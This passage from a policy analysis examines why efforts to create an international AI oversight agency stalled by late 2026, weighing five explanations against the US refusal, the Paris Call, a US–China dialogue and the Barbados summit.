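| France | An international framework, and its own Paris Call for AI Security |
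| Guterres | A risk-management framework within a year |

China refused less openly than the United States. In the Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, supported international cooperation, but China did not sign the call either, and it already had its own organization in Shanghai. France also started a separate initiative. According to dpa-AFX, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by late November, and President Macron wanted to make accepting its principles a condition for market access. That would give the principles some force without an agency.

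Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, and the next day the US government announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them an AI dialogue. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway system for an attack, but it gives neither government a right to inspect the other's laboratories.

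On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord, which provides for internal controls, a board committee and the external auditor. The accord came eight days after the Norwegian–Finnish call and gave the administration an answer to the demand for audits.

The November summit in Barbados did not change the American position. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described Guterres's proposed framework as "not a treaty" and said countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to take part. Guterres also wanted about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, but the hosts' closing statement named no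 donors.

### How the five explanations fare

The explanation that no usable design existed looks weaker after 2026. MIRI had published a full treaty draft the year before, and researchers had also proposed inspection methods, certification and allied laboratories. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) added a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. None of these designs was complete, and nobody could yet reliably check what a chip had been used to train. But Trump rejected international control as such, rather than asking for better chip monitoring or objecting to a voting rule. The explanation remains plausible for countries such as Norway, whose leaders asked for an institution without describing one, because better designs would still matter to a government willing to negotiate.

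**No major state wanted it.** This explanation gains the most support, because the United States has now publicly refused, whereas in 2023 it was silent. It also fits the Baruch Plan, the delays over chemical weapons and the failure of the biological protocol. But Germany, a major state by most standards, signed the call, so it is more accurate to say that support was missing from the countries with the leading developers. Trump's remarks about staying ahead of China also fit the argument about dominance, although the reasons a president gives in public may not be the ones he acts on.

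**One explanation is that governments did not believe in the danger.** More governments asked for an institution after the break-ins than before them, so visible danger probably increased support. But in June 2026, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks. A government can evidently take some AI risks seriously and want to deal with them alone. These actions do not show what Trump privately thinks about extinction, and a worse disaster might still change his policy.

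One explanation is that **the analogies did not fit**, and some experts still think so. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. The Norwegian–Finnish call, however, listed functions, as Ho and colleagues had recommended in 2023, and mentioned neither the IAEA nor CERN. The United States opposed a global body anyway. The comparison was therefore probably not the main obstacle, though the difficulty Kozyulin describes would remain whatever the agency was called.

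**The time was too short.** If governments had moved as fast as they did in creating the IAEA, they would have agreed on a text by the spring of 2026. No government is known to have circulated draft articles for an AI inspectorate, so slow drafting is probably not the reason. A more modest body could be set up without a treaty, as the Financial Action Task Force was. The September 2026 call is too recent to judge this way, since it was less than three months old in early December.

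The comparison between 2023 and 2026 is badly confounded. Designs improved and the incidents became more serious, but the United States also changed presidents, companies invested far more in AI, and new panels and dialogues gave governments something else to support. Trump's dislike of global regulation might have led him to refuse an agency for almost any technology, so we can't infer from his refusal what Biden would have done with a finished draft in 2023. The American government didn't want an agency in either year, so the comparison also cannot show that American support would have been enough.

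People who once called for an agency also adjusted to the politics. Hassabis had suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need an equivalent of the IAEA. In the summer of 2026 he proposed a self-regulatory body for the American industry, modeled on the one that oversees securities brokers, and Altman and Musk praised the idea. Aguirre (2026) wrote in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, that every country should license AI companies, make them liable for harm and exclude unsafe ones from its market. These are all national measures. Calls for an agency may therefore be scarce partly because people doubt Washington would accept one.

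Trager's latest proposal would better test whether an agency needs a sponsor in Washington or Beijing. He sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China for now, but thinks other countries could help start a standards body within months. Like the organization he proposed with colleagues in 2023, it would certify countries and use trade restrictions to put pressure on the rest. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and Germany could withhold the optics. Both countries have signed the call for an institution. He expects the United States and China to join if enough of their trading partners do. If other countries founded such a body and it changed what American or Chinese developers did, the lack of a sponsor in Washington or Beijing would look much less decisive than it does now.
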